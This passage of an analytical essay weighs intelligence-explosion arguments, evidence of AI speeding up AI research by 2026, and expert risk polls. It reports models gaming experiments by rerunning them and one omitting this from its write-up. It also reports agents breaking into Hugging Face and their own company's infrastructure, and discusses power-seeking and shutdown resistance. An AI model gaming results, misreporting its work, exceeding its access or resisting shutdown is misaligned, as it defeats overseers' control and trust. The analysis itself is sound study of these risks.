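A simple growth equation makes this question more precise. Let I be a system's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = Iʳ.

The exponent r describes how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. For r other than 1 the solution is

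I(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)),

and for r = 1 it is eᵗ. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double its ability if it kept to its starting pace.

| r | Ability at t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | At t = 10 | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 | Gets longer |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | About 22,000 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | No value, since the curve becomes infinite at t = 2 | Gets shorter |

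When r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. Real machines would run short of chips or electricity long before that, and the equation would stop applying, but their ability might increase enormously first. A low r is only partly reassuring, because when r is 0.5 ability still reaches 36 times its starting level, even without an explosion.

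If machines could advance only by brute force, and each extra unit of ability took twice the resources of the last, growth would be slower than in any row of the table. If they kept finding good shortcuts, growth could match any row. Complexity theory can establish the resources needed to solve particular problems with known methods, or prove that certain methods cannot work. It doesn't show how many useful shortcuts remain undiscovered or whether a smarter system would find the next one sooner, so the value of r has to be measured.

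Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had debated rapid self-improvement in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical, in blog posts later collected as a book. He tried to organise the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). The key unknown, he argued, was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which curves the historical record rules out.

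The record is hard to interpret, which is presumably why he wanted the curves written down. Chess programs are one of his examples. If a program's rating rises by the same amount each time its computing power doubles, a sceptic can point out that each gain requires twice as much computing power as the last. A believer can reply that computing power has kept doubling, so the ratings have kept rising.

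Yudkowsky agreed with the October article that there had been very little formal work on the explosion itself. His 93-page report mainly proposes such work and does not settle the value of r, but it shows that the lack of formal work could just as well be a reason for uncertainty as for confidence.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* uses industrial data to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. In many industries, costs fall exponentially over time while production grows exponentially, and in the data production doubles in less time than costs take to halve. The steady progress may therefore reflect ever more effort rather than progress feeding on itself. Returns to optimising a system often diminish as the effort accumulates.

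Some invented numbers connect this to the equation. If production doubles every two years and costs halve every three, total effort has to grow by a factor of about 2.8 for each doubling of efficiency. Now let an AI supply the effort itself, at a rate proportional to its own ability. If total effort must grow by a factor of k for each doubling of ability, the growth equation follows with

r = 2 − log₂(k).

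If k is 2.8, r is about 0.5 and growth fades. If k is 2, r is 1. If k is 1.5, r is about 1.4 and the result is an explosion, even though each doubling takes more work than the one before. The sceptic is therefore right that returns can diminish and that this matters, but has to show that they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion. The calculation is also biased towards an explosion because it leaves out everything besides the AI's own effort, such as the supply of chips.

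### What AI contributed to research by 2026

Experimenting is the easiest of Dietterich's steps for a system that works on AI. Most experiments in AI are training runs, so an agent with access to processors can carry them out by itself, without the laboratory a chemist would need.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can find simplifying structure that people have missed. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the least total length. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network and it makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades without success. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They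 had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

This is a discovery of the kind Dietterich meant, but it does not overcome exponential running time, because the spanning-tree problem is not NP-hard. Earlier methods were already so fast that the practical gain is tiny. The discovery also does not obviously make the next one easier, as an intelligence explosion would require.

Improvements to AI itself are better evidence for that. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a new training method from human research, cut the time by 21%. AI systems helped with four recent improvements, but the deep contributions the paper describes came from people. In another case, an AI method made a routine used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who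 set that task said the method's strategy resembled that of the best humans, "but executed better".

Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models could come up with something deeper in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for 125 days. They asked each model to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or could use the internet.

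Fable 5's technique did not help. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would improve their scores, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. This resembles the cheating METR found in o3, and it means a person has to check the work, which uses up some of the time saved.

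Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies that suggest the bottleneck is judgement instead. In each, agents did all the engineering on the central question of an unpublished paper, but the paper's authors rejected the results.

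These samples are small. The Epoch test used one invention, and most human researchers would also fail to match a particular good paper on demand. Owen and Bye wrote that recent models did far better than models would have done a year earlier. The results are good evidence against full automation in 2026 but weak evidence about 2028.

### Measured speed-ups

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the work of improving AI, so the pace of that work at AI companies is more direct evidence than any test. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to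 delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In interviews with OpenAI, staff said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights about the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in coming up with ideas.

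Finishing tasks faster does not speed up research by the same amount, because the remaining work still takes time. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − a + a/s).

If agents do half of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would only double its pace. If they do 95% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes 6.9 times as fast. Partial automation can therefore look disappointing for a long time and then speed up research a great deal as the last human tasks are automated. A shortage of computing power can hold research back in the same way.

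METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported METR's tentative view that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

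Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, on which agents do best.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). FutureSearch noted that, according to the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the model had reached neither of the company's warning levels for automated AI research. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

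Under the growth equation, if a benchmark index behaves like the logarithm of ability, r = 1 gives a straight line and a higher r gives a line that keeps getting steeper. Anthropic's line has become steeper on METR's figures, while Google DeepMind reported a steady one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared curves of several shapes on four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. A pair of straight lines fitted best of all the shapes, including a curve that steepens continuously. The likely cause of the speed-up was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

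A single bend in a trend line could reflect a one-off innovation or the early part of an explosion, and nobody can yet tell which. Companies were also adding computing power throughout, so part of the growth came from outside the feedback loop. The 2026 evidence does undermine the idea that the process is too far-fetched to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

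### Autonomy and resources

Dietterich relied on people to limit what new systems receive, so it matters how much people now give them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the figure for top researchers at $23,000.

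Tests now allow more computing time as well. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gave an agent ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor, to train a small model. Epoch AI's test allowed 3,000 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a research group that works with several universities, has designed tasks that use up to 20,864 H100-hours per run.

OpenAI's agents also start other agents, which is a modest version of what Dietterich feared. But these subagents are copies of existing models, not new designs. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By December 2026, no system was publicly known to have designed a better successor and given it the means to do the same.

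His claim that limiting resources is easy has held up less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without having to persuade anyone to give them more access. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened controls. People could still impose limits, but they did so only after the agents had exceeded the earlier ones.

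Financial pressure makes limits harder to keep. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further because it might be skilled at cyberattacks, and in the following week the processors allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. An engineer can do what Dietterich asked by limiting one device in a test, but a company that does the same leaves valuable processors idle, and its competitors may not be limiting anything.

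Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. In November Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on loss alone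 and still build a much better AI researcher.

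## Expert opinion and the case for working on near-term problems first

Dietterich and Horvitz ranked superintelligence low among AI risks partly because of the complexity argument. They also relied on the judgement of other AI researchers, through the AAAI panel of 2008–09, and thought near-term problems deserved attention first. Others polled AI researchers between 2012 and 2017.

### Polls about dates

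Etzioni, who had been on the panel, ran the poll whose respondents were closest to the authors' own circle. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honoured for long and significant work. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records 80 answers. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni presented this in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

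He was arguing against Bostrom, whose book had drawn on surveys of AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the main survey, which 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. To avoid loaded terms, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely superintelligence would be once such machines existed, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

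| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machines by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
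| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The bottom row over-represents people who already expected such machines. The largest group came from conferences on general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and its members were the most likely to reply. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers by citations.

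Those 29 respondents are the fairest comparison with Etzioni's fellows. On average, they gave an 8% chance of existential catastrophe and a further 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. With so few answers, one person changing from 0 to 100% would move the average by more than three points. But even if all 71 who did not reply would have answered zero, the average chance of existential catastrophe for all 100 would still be about 2.3%.

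The answers partly support Dietterich and Horvitz. The most cited authors gave a median probability of 5% that superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence within two years, so they thought a very fast intelligence explosion unlikely. But they did not think superintelligence itself was improbable, and three quarters of the fellows Etzioni surveyed expected it eventually.

In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists, more than two decades later than the median of 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

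### Whether a distant danger is a danger

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected mainly that his poll covered when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted Russell among those who saw no threat, although Russell was one of the best-known people warning of one.

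Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that Bostrom had asked about danger in his survey, and that more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors, which Dafoe and Russell compared to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap.

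Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data, that his article had offered unique data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He left the remaining differences for time to settle and did not address the objection that his question was only about dates.

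That objection is correct. The poll is good evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence before about 2041, but it provides no evidence about whether they feared it.

Etzioni later named signs that general AI was getting close. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *new article from oren etzioni*, lists them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. One such test uses sentences that take common sense to understand, like the one Selman borrowed from Etzioni for his 2015 slides: if a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, what was made of Styrofoam? Language models now answer such questions easily, and Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, although remote workers still help them. By Etzioni's criteria, general AI was much closer in 2026 than when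 he ran his poll.

Opinion had begun to shift before that poll. Selman wrote in the slides that the AAAI panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that relied on some other system for perception, and such systems now existed. More researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, but they did not agree on what to do.

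Selman had no survey, so this is one well-placed person's impression. Still, he co-chaired the panel and thought that many researchers had since changed their minds, which makes the panel's scepticism weaker support for an article published in 2015. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, also listed eminent researchers who took the risk seriously, to counter the idea that only outsiders did.

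The field had been divided since at least the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from that time of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

Researchers have also been poor at predicting their own field. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. More respondents chose cognitive science (47.9%) than neural networks (39.6%), but nearly all the progress since has been based on neural networks. This is a reason to distrust both confident reassurance and precise dates for superintelligence.

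### Machines that are "too dumb"

Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh argued for near-term work on different grounds. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), he wrote that the threat comes from machines that are "too dumb", not too smart. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines rise until they pass people. AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but it could only play Go and needed a person to move the stones.

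Bundy worried that people would see such a victory and assume that the machine was clever in other ways too. They might then trust a medical program with a disease it didn't cover. This would endanger individual patients but not humanity. To prevent it, he wanted systems to have a model of their own limits so that they could warn users when a task was outside them. Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for much the same.

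Bundy also used the idea to explain the October article, in which Dietterich and Horvitz played down the fears of Hawking and others but then listed several threats from AI. He called this an "apparent paradox" and resolved it by arguing that every threat they listed comes from AI being too dumb.

Bundy's idea that the danger comes from machines being too dumb fits bugs, the car that takes its passenger's instructions too literally, and software that cannot tell when it needs a human driver. It does not fit economic effects, because a machine must be competent at a job to replace the person doing it. Bundy discussed jobs separately and called the automation of most employment another potential existential threat. He expected people to remain necessary for a long time to coordinate narrow systems and handle unusual cases.

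Bundy conceded that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. His example was "Star Wars", the American missile defence proposal of 1983, in which lasers would have had to destroy Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, leaving no time for a person to decide. He and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was supposed to prevent. A rising moon and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, and people had stopped any retaliation. Dietterich and Horvitz similarly wrote that a dangerous autonomous system need not be particularly intelligent.

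Communications of the ACM printed an exchange about the article between Bundy and Myriam Abramson, a reader in Arlington, Virginia. Abramson objected that a few famous systems were a poor sample of the field. She said deep learning had reached human-level scores in vision and speech, and she could imagine general intelligence spread across communication networks and connected devices in the near future. Some programs were narrow by design, she argued, but that did not show that smart machines were harmless. Bundy replied that AI was narrow because nobody had yet achieved general intelligence, which still looked distant. He said Abramson was making the mistake he had described, extrapolating from success in one area to success everywhere.

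Bundy's main reason for setting aside the larger danger was that AI systems were narrow. That was true in 2017, but they are now far less narrow. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas for a new algorithm and also broke into AISI's hardened network, though nobody designed it for either task. Bundy's advice about overconfidence still applies, because AI agents remain much better at some research tasks than at others.

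Dubhashi and Lappin, who called job losses the substantive threat in their 2017 article, objected more generally that much or all of the case for existential risk seems to rest on "mere logical possibility". They argued that faster chips do not by themselves produce better ideas, that the recent successes were in narrow tasks with plenty of labelled data, and that none of the algorithms repeatedly improved itself.

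Because many disasters are logically possible, Dubhashi and Lappin thought society should respond to one only when it had a good estimate of the risk and understood the technology well enough to know what would help. They thought climate change and gene editing met this standard but superintelligence did not. They judged the probability of superintelligence "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future, and wrote that most leading researchers agreed. Polls gave this claim limited support. The fellows Etzioni polled expected superintelligence to take a long time, but three quarters of them thought it would eventually arrive. The most cited authors polled by Müller and Bostrom did not consider the chance of a catastrophe negligible if high-level machine intelligence arrived.

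### Insurance against an unlikely loss

Russell and colleagues had already answered the objection that the risk is too improbable to work on. They wrote that the probability "need not be high, merely nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes although most never burn down.

They also doubted that anyone could be confident the probability was negligible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Such stories show that eminent experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, since people tend to forget the dismissals that turned out to be right.

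Some simple arithmetic shows when a low probability justifies spending. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and f the fraction of the risk that some precaution removes. A precaution that costs c is worth buying, on average, if

p × f × L > c.

Suppose a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, and a sprinkler system that halves the risk costs $100 a year. The system is worth having because it prevents an average loss of $150 a year. If the chance of fire is only 1 in 10,000, it prevents an average loss of $15 a year, which is less than it costs. The system breaks even when the annual chance of fire is c/(fL) = $100/(0.5 × $300,000), or 1 in 1,500.

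Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and $10 million in research funding, the amount Musk gave in 2015, would remove 1% of the risk. The research is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000. Few of the people polled would have put the probability lower than that.

The conclusion depends just as heavily on f, however. If the research removes only a millionth of the risk, the probability has to be above 10%. The comparison with home insurance is weakest here, because an insurer pays whether or not anyone understands fire, while research on a machine nobody has built may achieve nothing. When Dubhashi and Lappin demand enough understanding to respond, they are in effect claiming that f was tiny. Russell and colleagues' best reply is the rest of their agenda, which describes specific problems that researchers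 could already work on, such as designing systems that do not resist being switched off.

The argument also does not show that long-term research should come first. Dietterich and Horvitz supported such research and disputed only its priority. Suppose that $10 million spent on safer self-driving cars would prevent ten deaths. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is 1 in 1,000, and the same money spent on long-term research would remove 1/100,000 of that risk, the research would prevent 80 deaths on average. If it would remove only 1/1,000,000 of the risk, it would prevent 8, and the cars should come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the risk the research would remove, which nobody knew to within a factor of ten.

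If researchers in 2030 would know enough to do the work ten times better, it could make sense to save most of the money until then, unless the danger might arrive first or the research would take decades. Etzioni's poll was therefore relevant to when the work should start, though it could not show whether the work was needed.

### Opinion since 2022

Researchers' answers about extinction have changed less than their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction, the same as in 2016. In a larger survey in 2023, the 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast in the previous year's survey. Their median probability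 of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was again 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%, raised by a minority who gave much higher figures. It also reports that the median answer to a similar question among the audience of an event at Harvard was between 40% and 60%, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on who answers.

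AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 5% figure by noting that the 2023 survey used four differently worded questions. Three had a median of 5% and one had 10%, so the figure does not depend on the wording of a single question. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts summed up its 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Surveys that ask people what worries them most give very different results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 answers to an open question from University College London. Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

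Karanam reads this as a corrective to the talk of extinction, but it doesn't contradict the 5% estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers support Dietterich and Horvitz's sense that their colleagues cared more about near-term problems.

They support the October list itself less well, since its five classes do not include malicious use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 272 experts, who chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose them, and the concentration of power ranked second with 23.5%.

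Researchers may disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to look them up. Either way, someone skilled at building AI may not have considered how it could go wrong.

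Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not show how dangerous they thought AI was, since someone might want a slower pace to protect jobs.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which is more specific about the danger. They see "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further, writing of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control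 "in the very near term", quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

People choose whether to sign a statement, so the number of signatures does not show what share of the field agrees. But the 2008–09 panel had found that warnings at the time came mostly from outside the field, while these warnings came from people building the systems.

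### Dietterich and Horvitz since 2023

Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He liked other questions, but thought the survey focused on how much to worry rather than on "doing a careful risk analysis and setting policy".

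Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Only about 14% of those invited took part. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face also ignored her invitation, and she suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

Dietterich is right that an estimate which assumes such a machine will be built overstates the danger if nobody ever builds one. But the correction may be small. If there is a 25% chance that nobody builds one, a 5% risk falls only to 3.75%.

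He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and noted that the survey did not ask them to justify their predictions. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the AAAI panel and the October article, neither of which published a careful analysis. He proposed funding research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. He and Horvitz had similarly called for deeper study of loss of control in 2015.

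Horvitz's 2024 priorities list loss of control among the catastrophes to study, and Dietterich advised on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But neither document gives either man's own estimate of the danger.

### METR's review of the risk at Anthropic

By late 2026, outside reviewers had begun to do the kind of analysis Dietterich wanted, each time for a specific company's models. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

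METR judged the risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Bundy had also relied on AI's limited ability, as had Dietterich and Horvitz when they pointed to how little progress AI had made towards general intelligence. This is a good reason while it holds, but every improvement in the models weakens it. METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

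## Comparison with accounts that break a catastrophe into steps

The limited ability that reassured METR shows how one missing condition can rule out a disaster that requires several. In an argument of this kind, a premise chain, the catastrophe follows if each of several claims is true, and one false claim breaks the argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a later report by Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy use premise chains. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote a risk list, in which any harm can occur without the others. For example, hackers would be no less dangerous if engineers made every handover between car and driver safe.

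### Adding and multiplying

The expected harm from a risk list is a sum. If each risk has a probability p and would cause a loss L, the total for five risks is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄ + p₅L₅.

The probability at the end of a premise chain is a product:

P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the probability of a claim if all the earlier claims are true, so it can look odd out of context. Someone who gives a 40% probability to the premise that AI disempowers humanity may mean 40% in a world where AI has already done enormous damage, which is very different from putting the overall chance at 40% today.

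Readers can misjudge the overall probability from either a list of separate risks or a chain of premises. If five independent risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), which is more than most people would guess. If an argument depends on five independent premises that are each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9⁵).

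A single risk on a list can also involve more than one step. For example, an accident in a supervised self-driving car happens only if the car makes a dangerous mistake and the supervisor misses it.

### Bostrom's argument

The argument in *Superintelligence* has roughly four steps:

1. People may well build a superintelligence this century, and it could bring any resource on Earth under its control.
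2. Its goals need not match people's, because intelligence does not determine what an agent is trying to achieve.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. The first superintelligence could get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it.

People could threaten such a system, and they depend on resources it could use. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, calls the conclusion a "plausible default outcome", which is weaker than a prediction.

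Bostrom (2012) had already defended the two steps about goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, which he called the "orthogonality thesis". A superintelligence could, for instance, care only about calculating more digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't show that engineers would find it hard to give a system better goals.

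The claim about subgoals is the "instrumental convergence thesis". Bostrom named five things that help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to compute pi will compute fewer digits if someone turns it off or retrains it to do something else, so staying on and keeping its goal help it even if it doesn't fear death.

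Such a machine might seek more resources even if its goal were modest. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if nothing else would serve the goal better, the agent has a reason to keep checking and to acquire more resources for it.

Bostrom also allowed for exceptions, since expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily acquire resources or that has equally powerful competitors. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a similar result with a formal model. He found "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might predict little, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give until its goals are known. He found the idea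 more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The steps about subgoals and a decisive advantage are therefore linked, so someone who doubts that one system could overtake all the others should also be less sure that it would try to do so.

Thorstad (2026) went further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the case is unproved, though not refuted.

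The economist Robin Hanson disputed the last step. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, quotes his objection that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". If so, one project would struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and Dietterich and Horvitz made a similar argument that October.

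Brundage compares a superintelligence to a genie that does what people asked and "not what we wished we had asked". His example, from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, is an AI that is supposed to keep people safe and happy and does so by putting them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. This supports Dietterich and Horvitz's description of such stories as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. But the Sorcerer's Apprentice covers only the step about goals, because the broom does not try to keep the apprentice from using the axe on it.

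### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put a probability on every step of a similar argument. He relied less than Bostrom on a very fast rise in ability or on a single system that dominates the world, and he did not require superintelligence. His argument is about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
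- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: their model of the world is good enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

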